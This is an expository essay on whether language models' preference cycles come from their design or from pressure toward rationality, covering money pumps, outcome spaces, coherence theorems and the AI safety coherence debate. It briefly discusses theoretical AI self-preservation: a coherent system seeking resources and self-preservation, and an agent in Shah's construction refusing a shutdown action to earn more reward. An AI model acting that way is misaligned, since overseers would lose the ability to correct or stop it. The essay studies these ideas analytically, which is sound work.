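# Where coherence in AI decisions comes from: system design or pressure toward rationality

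## The question and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, preferences or choices are coherent when they satisfy stated consistency conditions over a stated set of outcomes. Language models' choices are often incoherent. If a model is asked to choose between two of three options in each of three separate prompts, it may pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A. No ranking of the three options yields those answers. One explanation is that the system's design produces the cycle, in which case more training of the same kind won't remove it. Another is that the system hasn't had enough training that penalizes inconsistent choices.

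Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They drew on the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, and asked the model many times which of two people to sacrifice. It tended to pick the male athlete over the male executive and the male executive over the old woman, yet it strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete. To test whether random noise or the wording of the prompt could explain this, they put each pair to the model in four wordings and both orders, and compared the results with what any single ranking plus independent noise could produce. The violations were too large for a single ranking with noise to explain, even when the comparison stayed within one wording and one order.

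Other models also make choices that run in a circle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calls three such choices a circular triad. It reviews earlier work and finds that these triads are common, at rates that vary by model and task and are higher for weaker judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, both old models by now. *Can LLMs Rank?* also distinguishes cycles from instability. A program that shuffles the options at random before each run, and answers every question from that order, never produces a cycle within a run, though its ranking changes between runs. A different program could give the same answers in every run and still produce a cycle each time.

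### Preferences and the outcomes they are about

A preference is a comparison by an agent, which either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference relation always ranges over a specified set of items, usually mutually exclusive ones. When the items are the results of choices, that set is the agent's outcome space. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires a final outcome to describe everything about the world that the agent cares about. If an agent cares which day it eats a pear, then a pear on Monday and a pear on Tuesday are two outcomes. Outcomes can be distinguished in several ways, and preferences that form a cycle under one of them can stop forming a cycle under another.

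Transitivity means that if an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the standard case against violating it with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and will pay 10 cents for each swap it likes. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, and ends up with the apple it began with and 30 cents less.

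This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. An agent that accepts all three trades follows a dominated strategy, which means that another available plan never does worse and sometimes does better. Here the better plan is to keep the apple and make no trades. The pump works only if the agent cares about money as well as fruit and stays willing to pay something for each swap, however much it has already paid. The agent must also consider the trades one at a time, because an agent that foresaw the whole series might refuse the first offer. Gustafsson builds other pumps for agents with foresight.

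Most real choices have uncertain results, so the theory needs preferences over lotteries. A lottery (Gustafsson's word is "prospect") assigns a probability to each outcome. Its expected utility is the average of the numerical values, or utilities, of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Let an apple have utility 3, a pear 2 and a quince 1. A coin toss between an apple and a quince has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed pear. No such numbers exist for the agent in the fruit cycle, because the apple would need a higher utility than the pear, the pear a higher utility than the quince, and the quince a higher utility than the apple.

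Transitivity and completeness are two of the four axioms that together guarantee an expected-utility representation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses all four axioms to test language models. It is a separate claim that rational agents must obey the axioms, and the essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments for this claim rest on assumptions that may be false.

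The usual way to learn what a language model prefers is revealed preference, which means inferring preferences from what an agent chooses rather than what it says it prefers. That distinction is less clear for a language model, because its choices and its statements both come out as text. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop the reference to mental states. Most economists have not followed him that far, but the method suits systems that answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models on invented budgets and bets, where the consistency of the answers can be checked without a human judge. It recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster ought to agree with the same model playing an investor.

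Choices can form a cycle even when the preferences behind them never do. *Transitivity of preferences* reconsiders data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and shows that the results of many fit a decision maker whose ranking is always transitive but can change from one moment to the next. If a third of the answers come from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B, then A is chosen over B two times in three, and so are B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues propose similarly that language models behave as if their overall choices came from several internally consistent orderings. They make no claim about the mechanism.

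### Four things called architecture

Someone who blames a model's architecture for the cycle may have any of four things in mind.

The network is the arrangement of layers that turns a text into probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Engineers choose the arrangement, and training sets the numerical weights inside it.

The training objective is the score that training adjusts those weights to improve. For a language model, the score at first measures how accurately the model predicts the next word in existing text. Developers usually add a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, that rewards the answers human raters like.

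A system's behaviour also depends on the rule that turns the network's probabilities into outputs. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* uses the example of the string "long explanations of AI are", after which a network might give "dull" a probability of 0.4 and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. With the same network, greedy selection always prints "dull", while sampling prints it about four times in ten.

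The last candidate is whatever planner or memory engineers build around the model. Even a plain chatbot has a simple form of memory, because the software feeds the whole conversation back to the network at every turn, so earlier answers can shape later ones. Andrews cites a more elaborate forecasting system in which a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event. Such a system could be more consistent than the model inside it.

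Unlike the other three, the training objective does not run when the finished system makes a choice. It acts beforehand, through the weights. "Architecture" is therefore best reserved for the network, the output rule and any planner or memory, with training named separately. The distinction matters for reading Goldstein, who says that architecture guarantees incoherence but also that his argument does not depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback or on the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. His argument depends on word prediction and the output rule. If a network gives 60% to A against B, 60% to B against C and 60% to C against A, greedy selection always picks the more probable option, so these slight preferences become a consistent cycle of choices.

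The explanations from design and from pressure are easiest to confuse when applied to training. Training looks like design because developers choose the objective, and like pressure because the objective penalises some outputs. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb their several orderings from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from annotators who apply different values to the same comparison. If they are right, the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B comes from its training, not from its layers or a shortage of training.

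Whether coherence comes from design or from pressure depends on whether the system became more coherent because inconsistency made it perform worse. Andrews reviews two experiments that differ on this point. In one, researchers rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts came to contradict each other less, although nobody had targeted consistency. That looks like pressure, since contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. In the other, researchers trained models to imitate a system that updates its probabilities correctly by Bayes' rule, and their probabilistic reasoning improved. This improvement may have had nothing to do with the disadvantages of inconsistency, since a model trained the same way to imitate an incoherent system would presumably have learned its incoherence.

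### Design, pressure and a mixed view

According to the design explanation, a system's architecture determines both which outcomes its choices are about and how coherent those choices are. This explanation is false if training can remove cycles in those choices without changing the form of the network, the output rule or the surrounding software, and if the improvement carries over to questions the training did not cover.

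According to the pressure explanation, a system comes to have definite outcomes and consistent choices because inconsistency puts it at a disadvantage, so training, selection or self-correction removes the inconsistency. Coherence pressure is any process that removes inconsistency for this reason. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three routes. An agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, its makers may have reason to build or select for consistency, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The explanation fails if preference cycles survive long training in which they lose the system reward, or if coherence is just as common where inconsistency was never a disadvantage. A weak pressure, or one the system cannot respond to, may leave no trace, so a fair test must first establish that the pressure was there.

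On the mixed view, design sets the possible outcomes and pressure puts them in order. Grace's examples fit this view. She expects an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls to settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin. An agent that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences are consistent once the day is part of the outcome. Andrews makes the related point, from economics, that coherence doesn't restrict which objective a system pursues. But neither says that design supplies the outcomes, and the mixed view is false if training can create or erase the distinctions a system cares about.

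The contrast between design and pressure comes from several debates, and none of these authors defends the whole of either side. Goldstein asks whether language models could have beliefs and desires. He argues that design limits their consistency, but offers no theory of where their outcomes come from. Grace was answering Rohin Shah's argument that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. She says that the strength of the pressure is unknown, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Their exchange is part of a longer debate among AI safety researchers. LessWrong's index of the posts, *Coherence Arguments*, includes essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Richard Ngo. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of an agent, which leaves open what any actual machine will do.

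The three views differ most clearly over what should happen when something about the system changes.

| Change | Design explanation | Pressure explanation | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scale, same design | Cycles remain | Cycles become rarer, provided that larger models also face more cost from inconsistency | Cycles become rarer among outcomes the system already distinguishes |
| Added reasoning before each answer | Little gain, unless earlier choices are in the same context | Gains, if the system can detect the conflict and benefits from resolving it | Better ordering of the same outcomes |
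| Further training that makes inconsistency costly | Narrow gains that fail on new questions | Broad and lasting gains | Broad gains, with the outcome space unchanged |
| New design, same training | A marked change in coherence | Little lasting change where the pressure is strong | New outcomes, which pressure then puts in order |

Goldstein makes the prediction about scale himself. He argues that more computing power will not make a network certain of a single next word, and that this uncertainty produces the cycles. He allows that a model may avoid them if it can see its earlier answers in the same conversation. Most of the other entries are inferences from the claims, and a defender of either explanation might want to amend them.

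Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, provide a first test of the rows on scale and reasoning. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most choiceworthy, and asked models to choose between each version and the same 30 rival statements. A coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. With reasoning switched off, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family met this standard in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. With reasoning on, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model scored lower than the middle one with or without it.

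The result on scale fits poorly with a simple pressure explanation, but size is a poor measure of pressure because larger and smaller models have different networks and often different training. Ajayi and colleagues also suspect that the way developers distil small models from large ones may make the small ones more coherent. The gains from reasoning fit poorly with the design explanation, since each choice went to the model as a separate call, so no shared conversation can account for them. A defender of the design explanation could reply that reasoning changes the system, because the model now writes text and reads it before answering. A cleaner experiment would hold the network, the output rule and the prompts constant, and vary only whether inconsistent answers lost reward during training.

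## What counts as an outcome

A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending the day where they began but $150 poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this trip as an example of incoherence, and Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines what one must assume for Yudkowsky to be right. The trades resemble the fruit swaps in the money pump, but the traveller could also be paying for a day out. Grace, of AI Impacts, gives a similar example in which an airline boasts that it has money-pumped a customer who flew home again, but the customer isn't worried.

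The traveller wasted $150 if the outcomes are the cities and the money left over, but if they are whole days, it may have spent that money on the day it wanted.

### Three meanings of "outcome space"

Suppose the traveller is a program that books its own trips. An observer lists which city it is in after each leg and how much money it has. This list is an outcome space in one sense of the term, the set an observer uses to judge whether choices are coherent.

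The program keeps more detail than the observer does. It stores its bank balance, the city, the weather, and a log of the places it has visited that day. People sometimes use "outcome space" to mean these distinctions, which the system represents internally.

The agent's choices may depend on only some of what it stores. Suppose tests show that it books a leg to any city missing from the log, and then a leg home, whether or not it is raining. Its choices then respond to differences in the city and the log, but not in the weather.

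The observer sees a cycle because they never recorded the log, which would have shown them a program that visits each city once and goes home. The program also stores the weather, but this doesn't affect what it does. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) imagines a more extreme case, in which part of a system predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the system does.

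The observer chooses which outcomes to list based on what they want to know. Learning what the program represents requires looking inside it, while the observer can learn which features affect its choices by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the choice changes.

That last method can count a bias as a preference. Suppose the program tends to book whichever city its screen lists first. Its choices respond to list position, so under a purely behavioural definition it prefers "San Jose, listed first" to "San Jose, listed second". Experimenters who swap the order of two options in a prompt usually assume instead that the options stay the same and only their presentation changes.

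These meanings are easy to confuse. For example, an observer might find a cycle over cities, call the program incoherent, and predict that it will correct itself to stop losing money. That prediction is reasonable only if the program's own choices are about cities and money.

### States and histories

The standard axioms for expected utility concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. Ngo points out that these preferences are also hypothetical. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so nobody can watch the agent make every choice in the set. After winning $1,000,000, it may care less about other prizes without being inconsistent. Yudkowsky's claim is instead about the observed behaviour of agents over time. He argues that sufficiently strong and general optimisation should remove any violation of coherence that a human could predict in advance, because such violations lead to dominated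 behaviour. To apply the axioms to a series of actions, one must first define the outcome of each action.

Ngo tries two definitions. On the first, outcomes are states, where a state is a snapshot of the whole world at one instant. Each state s has a fixed value r(s). The total value of being in it, V(s), is that fixed value plus the expected total value of whatever follows from the best available action:

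V(s) = r(s) + maxₐ E[V(s′)]

Here a is an action and s′ is the state it leads to. The formula is a Bellman equation, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. An agent is coherent on this definition if some assignment of values to states makes every action it has taken the best one available to it. Under this definition, the past matters only as evidence about the present and the future.

The traveller fails this test. Suppose it could have stayed put in any of the cities, and that a dollar is worth the same to it everywhere. Measure V in dollars, leaving out the money in its pocket. Its three purchases then require:

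V(San Jose) − 50 ≥ V(San Francisco)

V(Berkeley) − 50 ≥ V(San Jose)

V(San Francisco) − 50 ≥ V(Berkeley)

Adding the three lines and cancelling the values gives −150 ≥ 0, so no values will do.

Under the second definition, an outcome is a history, or what Ngo calls a world-trajectory, which is one complete way the universe could play out from beginning to end. Only one history ever occurs, and what the agent wants next may depend in any way on what it has already done. The traveller easily passes this test because it assigns more utility to histories in which it goes round in a circle than to other possible histories.

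Yudkowsky calls the trip a mistake, so he presumably doesn't count histories as outcomes. But no coherence theorem shows that an agent's preferences must be about states. The theorem about final states in the next section assumes such preferences. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to care about states needs a further argument, and Ngo knows of no compelling one.

He also thinks that considering only states leaves out some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that will find a reader in each of the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded. In year 900, there may be no record of whether anyone opened the book in year 400, or the record may be forged. Shah gave him another example, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. Playing only the last note while falsely believing that the rest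 has been played is not what this musician wants, although the final moment might be almost the same. Ngo adds that people who care about duties or virtues are better described as caring about histories, and that nearly everyone does so to some extent.

A technical objection from physics is that if the laws of nature are reversible, the exact present state of the universe contains all the information about the past, including who read which book. Ngo replies that expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on physics at that level. And if the objection succeeded, states would contain the whole past and have all the same problems as histories.

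Even without reversible physics, the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because it is a little older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip. If we call this new state San Francisco′, the third inequality should have V(San Francisco′) on its left side, so the values no longer cancel and the contradiction disappears. The traveller is therefore incoherent under the first definition only if the observer treats San Francisco and San Francisco′ as the same outcome.

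People constantly treat different states as the same outcome, mostly without noticing. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, an onlooker will probably call that inconsistent. Strictly speaking, accepting the second offer leads to a different state than accepting the first would have, because the person now remembers having turned down an ice cream. The onlooker ignores the memory because it seems unimportant. Coherence conditions don't require anyone to ignore it, and they allow an agent to care enormously about the exact pattern of static on a television.

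The traveller's behaviour could still be coherent in two other ways. First, its preferences might have changed after each leg, since the axioms don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo doubts that this matters much for very capable systems, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it stands to lose if its goals change. A commenter on the essay thought that even this conceded too much, because an agent that foresees a change in its goals could make a bargain with its future self that benefits both. Second, the traveller might be indifferent. An agent that values every state equally, however much money it has, can do anything without violating the first definition, a point Ngo added when he revised the essay. One can rule out such agents by stipulating that a coherent agent isn't indifferent too often, but what counts as "too often" is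 a matter of judgement.

Ngo concludes that the claim about optimised agents is informative only if outcomes are sorted by features that humans find important, excluding those that stretch over time. The theorems then no longer support the claim, because they don't address what humans find important. He would rather give up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later lost confidence in the usefulness of his two definitions, though not in the broad argument.

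### A utility function for any behaviour

The case of the traveller generalises. Shah shows that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function over histories. Take an agent's policy, the complete rule that gives its action after every possible history. Then define, for a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent receives one of these values at each step. Following the policy gives the maximum value of 1 every time, for a total of 3 over three steps. An agent that departs from the policy at one of those steps gets at most 2. Chance events don't change this, because following the policy gives 1 after any history they produce.

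This has a small gap if the policy can switch the agent off. Suppose the policy's third action does so, for a total reward of 3. An agent that refused that action would earn 0 for the third step, but it could then follow the policy for ten more steps and finish with 12. A commenter proposed giving no reward after the first departure from the policy. Refusing then earns 2, so the policy is best again. Shah had assumed that the agent runs forever, in which case either version works.

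He gives three examples of agents that count as maximisers of expected utility under the construction: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes whichever action starts with the letter A, and an agent whose policy was filled in at random, one action for each history. None of them seems to have goals, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, because it is unclear what they would lose.

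The claim that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour until someone restricts what the utilities may be about. AI Impacts likewise holds that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah uses the result to argue that we can't infer that a system has goals just because it is intelligent.

The utility function in this construction is written down afterwards by copying the robot's policy, so the construction does not show that the twitching robot computes a utility function or steers by one. It also does not show that such robots are likely. Shah agrees that nobody would build a brilliant system that merely twitches, and he treats what people will build as a separate question. He would expect a system that contained an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that engineers can write down has to be fairly simple.

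Physical limits also prevent most of the policies the construction permits from ever running on a machine, because a table listing an arbitrary action for every possible history would be larger than the universe. Shah replied that a robot with a random number generator wired to its motors needs no table. In any case, the limit on tables comes from physics and computing, not from the consistency conditions.

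In a later discussion, a critic objected that the construction works much less well once one specifies everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that expected-utility maximisation then has content. This is puzzling at first, because his construction already covers the policy's response to every possible history, whether or not it occurs.

Counterfactual choices restore content to the claim of coherence only if the histories on offer stay the same when the alternatives change. Suppose someone could offer the agent any two of three complete histories, x, y and z. If it would take x over y, y over z, and z over x, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function over histories fits them. But if history x includes the fact that the alternative was y, then x can't also be offered against z, and there is no cycle. An experimenter can get closer to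 the required test with software than with people, by restarting an identical copy of a program and changing only the options. The experimenter still has to decide that the change of options is not part of the outcome.

The same critic argued that this decision is usually easy for a real system. A bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and we can ask whether it uses that energy efficiently. The answer could be no, so the question isn't trivial. Shah accepted this for particular systems with an obvious scarce resource, but he rejects the abstract argument, which infers that a system has goals from its intelligence alone.

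### Grouping histories by what someone could care about

A useful definition of outcomes would fall somewhere between states, which are too few to express reasonable goals, and histories, which are so many that any behaviour can count as coherent. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai proposed a way to find one. He read Yudkowsky as saying that whatever process produces an agent will tend to detect and fix behaviour that is clearly a loss by that process's standards. The relevant outcomes are then the ones that might matter by those standards.

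Dai makes this exact by sorting all possible histories into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimisation process likely to exist in our part of the universe would distinguish between them. Each group is an outcome, and a utility function must give every history in a group the same value. He adds that treating outcomes as coarse descriptions of what people might care about is at least not unusual in decision theory.

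If a robot twitches in some random sequence R, Shah's function gives the top value to histories in which the robot follows R exactly. Presumably nobody and nothing cares whether it follows R or some other random sequence R′, so both kinds of history fall into the same group and must have the same utility. No permitted function makes R uniquely best, though one that values both sequences equally still allows the robot to follow either. But if the twitching uses energy that the robot could have used for something it does value, the robot is making a mistake, and Shah's construction can't be used to show otherwise.

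Under Dai's proposal, the traveller's two histories belong to different groups, because tourists and airlines care about the difference between a round trip and a day at home. An agent may therefore still prefer the round trip, so the proposal gives the theory some content without settling the case that started the dispute. The grouping also depends on which optimisers exist. If somebody built a machine that valued the sequence R for its own sake, that machine would be an optimisation process that distinguishes R from R′, and the groups would have to be split.

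Ngo replied by quoting Shah's essay, where Shah writes that if the argument is that no one would build an agent with such strange preferences, it then rests on empirical facts about humans or about the processes that build agents. Ngo added that coherence adds little to an argument based on facts about which goals to expect. Dai answered that his reading of the claim was still reasonable and that Shah's criticism did not apply to it.

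Dai shows that the claim can be stated so that it isn't empty. Ngo and Shah are right about where its content comes from, because the grouping alone excludes the twitching robot, and the grouping comes from facts about what optimisers care about. Shah has made the same point with an inference in which something not yet specified makes a system coherent over states, and that coherence then leads it to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Training that scores a system on results could be the unspecified cause, but that would have to be argued from how training works.

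Another commenter, less troubled by the missing formalism, said that advanced systems obviously won't be stupid in the way Yudkowsky describes. The commenter concluded that their outcomes must form some class larger than states and smaller than histories, and that the theorem would probably still have serious consequences for that class. Ngo answered that nobody had shown this. If an agent cares about keeping to certain rules, its best strategy may look like a violation of the axioms.

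### When a difference justifies a preference

Philosophers had come to the same difficulty in a different way. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying home, because turning down a mountaineering trip to stay home would be cowardly.

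With three outcomes, these preferences form a cycle. Maurice can object that there are four, because staying home after turning down the mountains is different from staying home after turning down Rome. Splitting "home" in two removes the cycle. But anyone could say the same about any cycle. The traveller could split San Francisco in two, and the agent in the fruit cycle could split the apple.

Broome answers that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, a rational person must be indifferent between them. If cowardice is a reason to think worse of staying at home, Maurice has four outcomes and his preferences are consistent, but if it isn't, he has three and his preferences are intransitive.

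The rule works only with a prior view of which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't supply one. Broome uses this point to argue against followers of David Hume who hold that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with each other. He argues that without some limit on what it is rational to care about, outcomes can be split freely, so requiring consistency rules out no preferences.

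In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier sets the limit by asking whether the agent was actually drawing the finer distinction when choosing. If Maurice never thought about cowardice, he can't use it afterwards to explain away the cycle. For the booking program, the equivalent would be to check whether it stores the log of visited cities and whether the log affects what it books. This test avoids any judgement about what ought to matter in the program's choices. Its drawback is that we would have to call a program coherent if it represented its options' list positions and chose by them.

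Broome's rule leads to a different answer, and for most practical purposes a better one. People who use a booking program have no reason to care which city came first on its screen, so they can count a choice that changes with the order as inconsistent. But they are applying their own standard, which doesn't show what the program's own outcomes are.

### Preferences without complete worlds

All of these proposals begin with a set of complete outcomes, whether fine or coarse. Abram Demski's essay "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" (2020) questions the need for such a set. In the usual picture, an agent first assigns a utility to each fully specified world, then averages those utilities to value everything else. A real agent never has a fully specified world in mind. It thinks about events, such as "I get to Berkeley by noon", which leave nearly everything else about the world unspecified.

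Demski turns to a framework from the 1960s by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences apply directly to events. For two events A and B that can't both happen, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the traveller gives a sunny afternoon in Berkeley a probability of 0.3 and a value of 6, and a rainy one a probability of 0.1 and a value of 2. An afternoon in Berkeley, sunny or rainy, must then have a value of (1.8 + 0.2) / 0.4 = 5. In Bolker's version of the theory, the traveller could divide "rainy" into light and heavy rain and keep dividing without ever reaching a smallest piece.

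Demski prefers this picture partly because of an example in which an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time in an endless future. If utility belongs to complete worlds and the agent must be able to compute it, this wish is a problem, because however long the agent sees the button go unpressed, someone could still press it later. An agent that values events avoids the problem by valuing the event "someone presses the button" and revising its expectations as it learns more.

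This framework still requires consistency. An agent that valued the afternoon in Berkeley at 8, above both the sunny and the rainy version, would violate the averaging rule. Demski removes the need for complete worlds, but somebody still has to decide which distinctions between events belong in the theory. If "the traveller goes round in a circle" is an event, the traveller may value it highly, and if list position defines events, a bias towards the first option can again look like a preference.

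### Whether consistency can select the outcomes

Consistency conditions alone cannot select an outcome space. If a series of choices contains a cycle, the cycle disappears when each outcome is defined to include the occasion of the choice, because no outcome then appears twice. It also disappears when outcomes are so coarse that every option leads to the same one, because any choice is then consistent with indifference. The finest and coarsest outcome spaces therefore pass every test of consistency for every agent, so the rule "use the outcomes that make the agent coherent" gives no reason to choose one over the other or to prefer anything in between.

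An experimenter can still get a real result by fixing the outcomes before looking at the choices and justifying the selection without mentioning coherence. In the Moral Machine experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the outcomes were the people the car might hit, and did not include the wording or order of the prompts. The model could have passed that test, but it failed. A defender might reply that the model values the old woman differently when the alternative is an athlete, but would need evidence for this. For example, they could show that the comparison changes what the model represents about her, or that treating her as two outcomes predicts the model's answers to new questions.

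The explanation from pressure also needs something other than consistency to determine what counts as a loss before any pressure can act on it. Spending $150 to travel in a circle is a disadvantage only to a traveller that would rather have kept the money, or to one whose training counts the money as lost.

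## What the coherence theorems prove

The best-known result about coherent preferences is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given and doesn't mention losses, so anyone who explains coherence by pressure toward rationality can't use it to determine what counts as a loss.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

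The theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries over a given set of outcomes. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X doesn't, the agent strictly prefers X, which we write as X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
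- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, for which pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

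X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. If an agent prefers an apple to a pear, it must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a quince to a coin toss between a pear and a quince. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for a chance at the second bar.

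The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that a function v represents the same preferences through expected utility if and only if v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive a and some b. If an apple, a pear and a quince have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between an apple and a quince has the same expected utility as a pear. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 35, 25 and 15, which preserves this equality. Squaring them gives 9, 4 and 1, which keeps the fruits in the same order but gives the toss an expected utility of 5 and the pear a utility of 4. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

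The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given. It holds whether the traveller's outcomes are cities and money or whole days, and it gives no reason to prefer either description. It also doesn't predict that any actual agent will satisfy the axioms.

### The missing link to dominated strategies

Writers on AI risk have often relied on the stronger claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They add that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that such systems will look like expected-utility maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the results cited for the first claim and argues that no theorem establishes it.

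| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | A similar result for preferences over events | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
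| Dutch book arguments | Someone can offer an agent bets that guarantee it a loss if its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, or if it updates them by the wrong rule | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It restricts only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

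Thornley thinks the claim originated in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities. In Thornley's view, the derivation fails because Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must rank all options.

Some readers objected that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that if an agent isn't shooting itself in the foot in some sense, we can view it as having some coherence property. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem presumably meets that definition. Thornley answered that his usage matches the literature, and that on any reading of Yudkowsky's definition, either no such theorem exists or the theorem can't support the conclusion about AI.

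Thornley is right about dominated strategies, and that claim matters more than the name. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fits the looser formula only if violating an axiom is self-defeating, and the argument about AI depends on showing that it is. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they aren't theorems about preferences alone, because they also need assumptions about how an agent plans.

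### Pumping an agent that sees ahead

The fruit cycle (apple over pear, pear over quince, quince over apple) shows why planning matters. Suppose the agent knows from the start that it can swap its apple for a quince, then the quince for a pear, and finally the pear plus ten cents for an apple. Gustafsson points out that this agent can avoid losing money by reasoning backwards. It would accept the final swap if it got that far, so swapping the quince for the pear would leave it with an apple and ten cents less. It prefers the quince to that, so it stops after the first trade.

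He then designs a pump that works on agents who reason this way. The agent again starts with an apple, and a trader makes up to three offers. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

1. Keep the apple and pay ten cents.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

If the trader got to offer 3, the agent would take the quince. Refusing offer 2 therefore means getting a quince, and the agent prefers a pear, so it would accept offer 2. That means refusing offer 1 leads to a pear. The agent prefers an apple to a pear, even at a cost of ten cents, so it accepts offer 1. It could have kept both the apple and the ten cents by refusing all three offers, and it knew this from the start.

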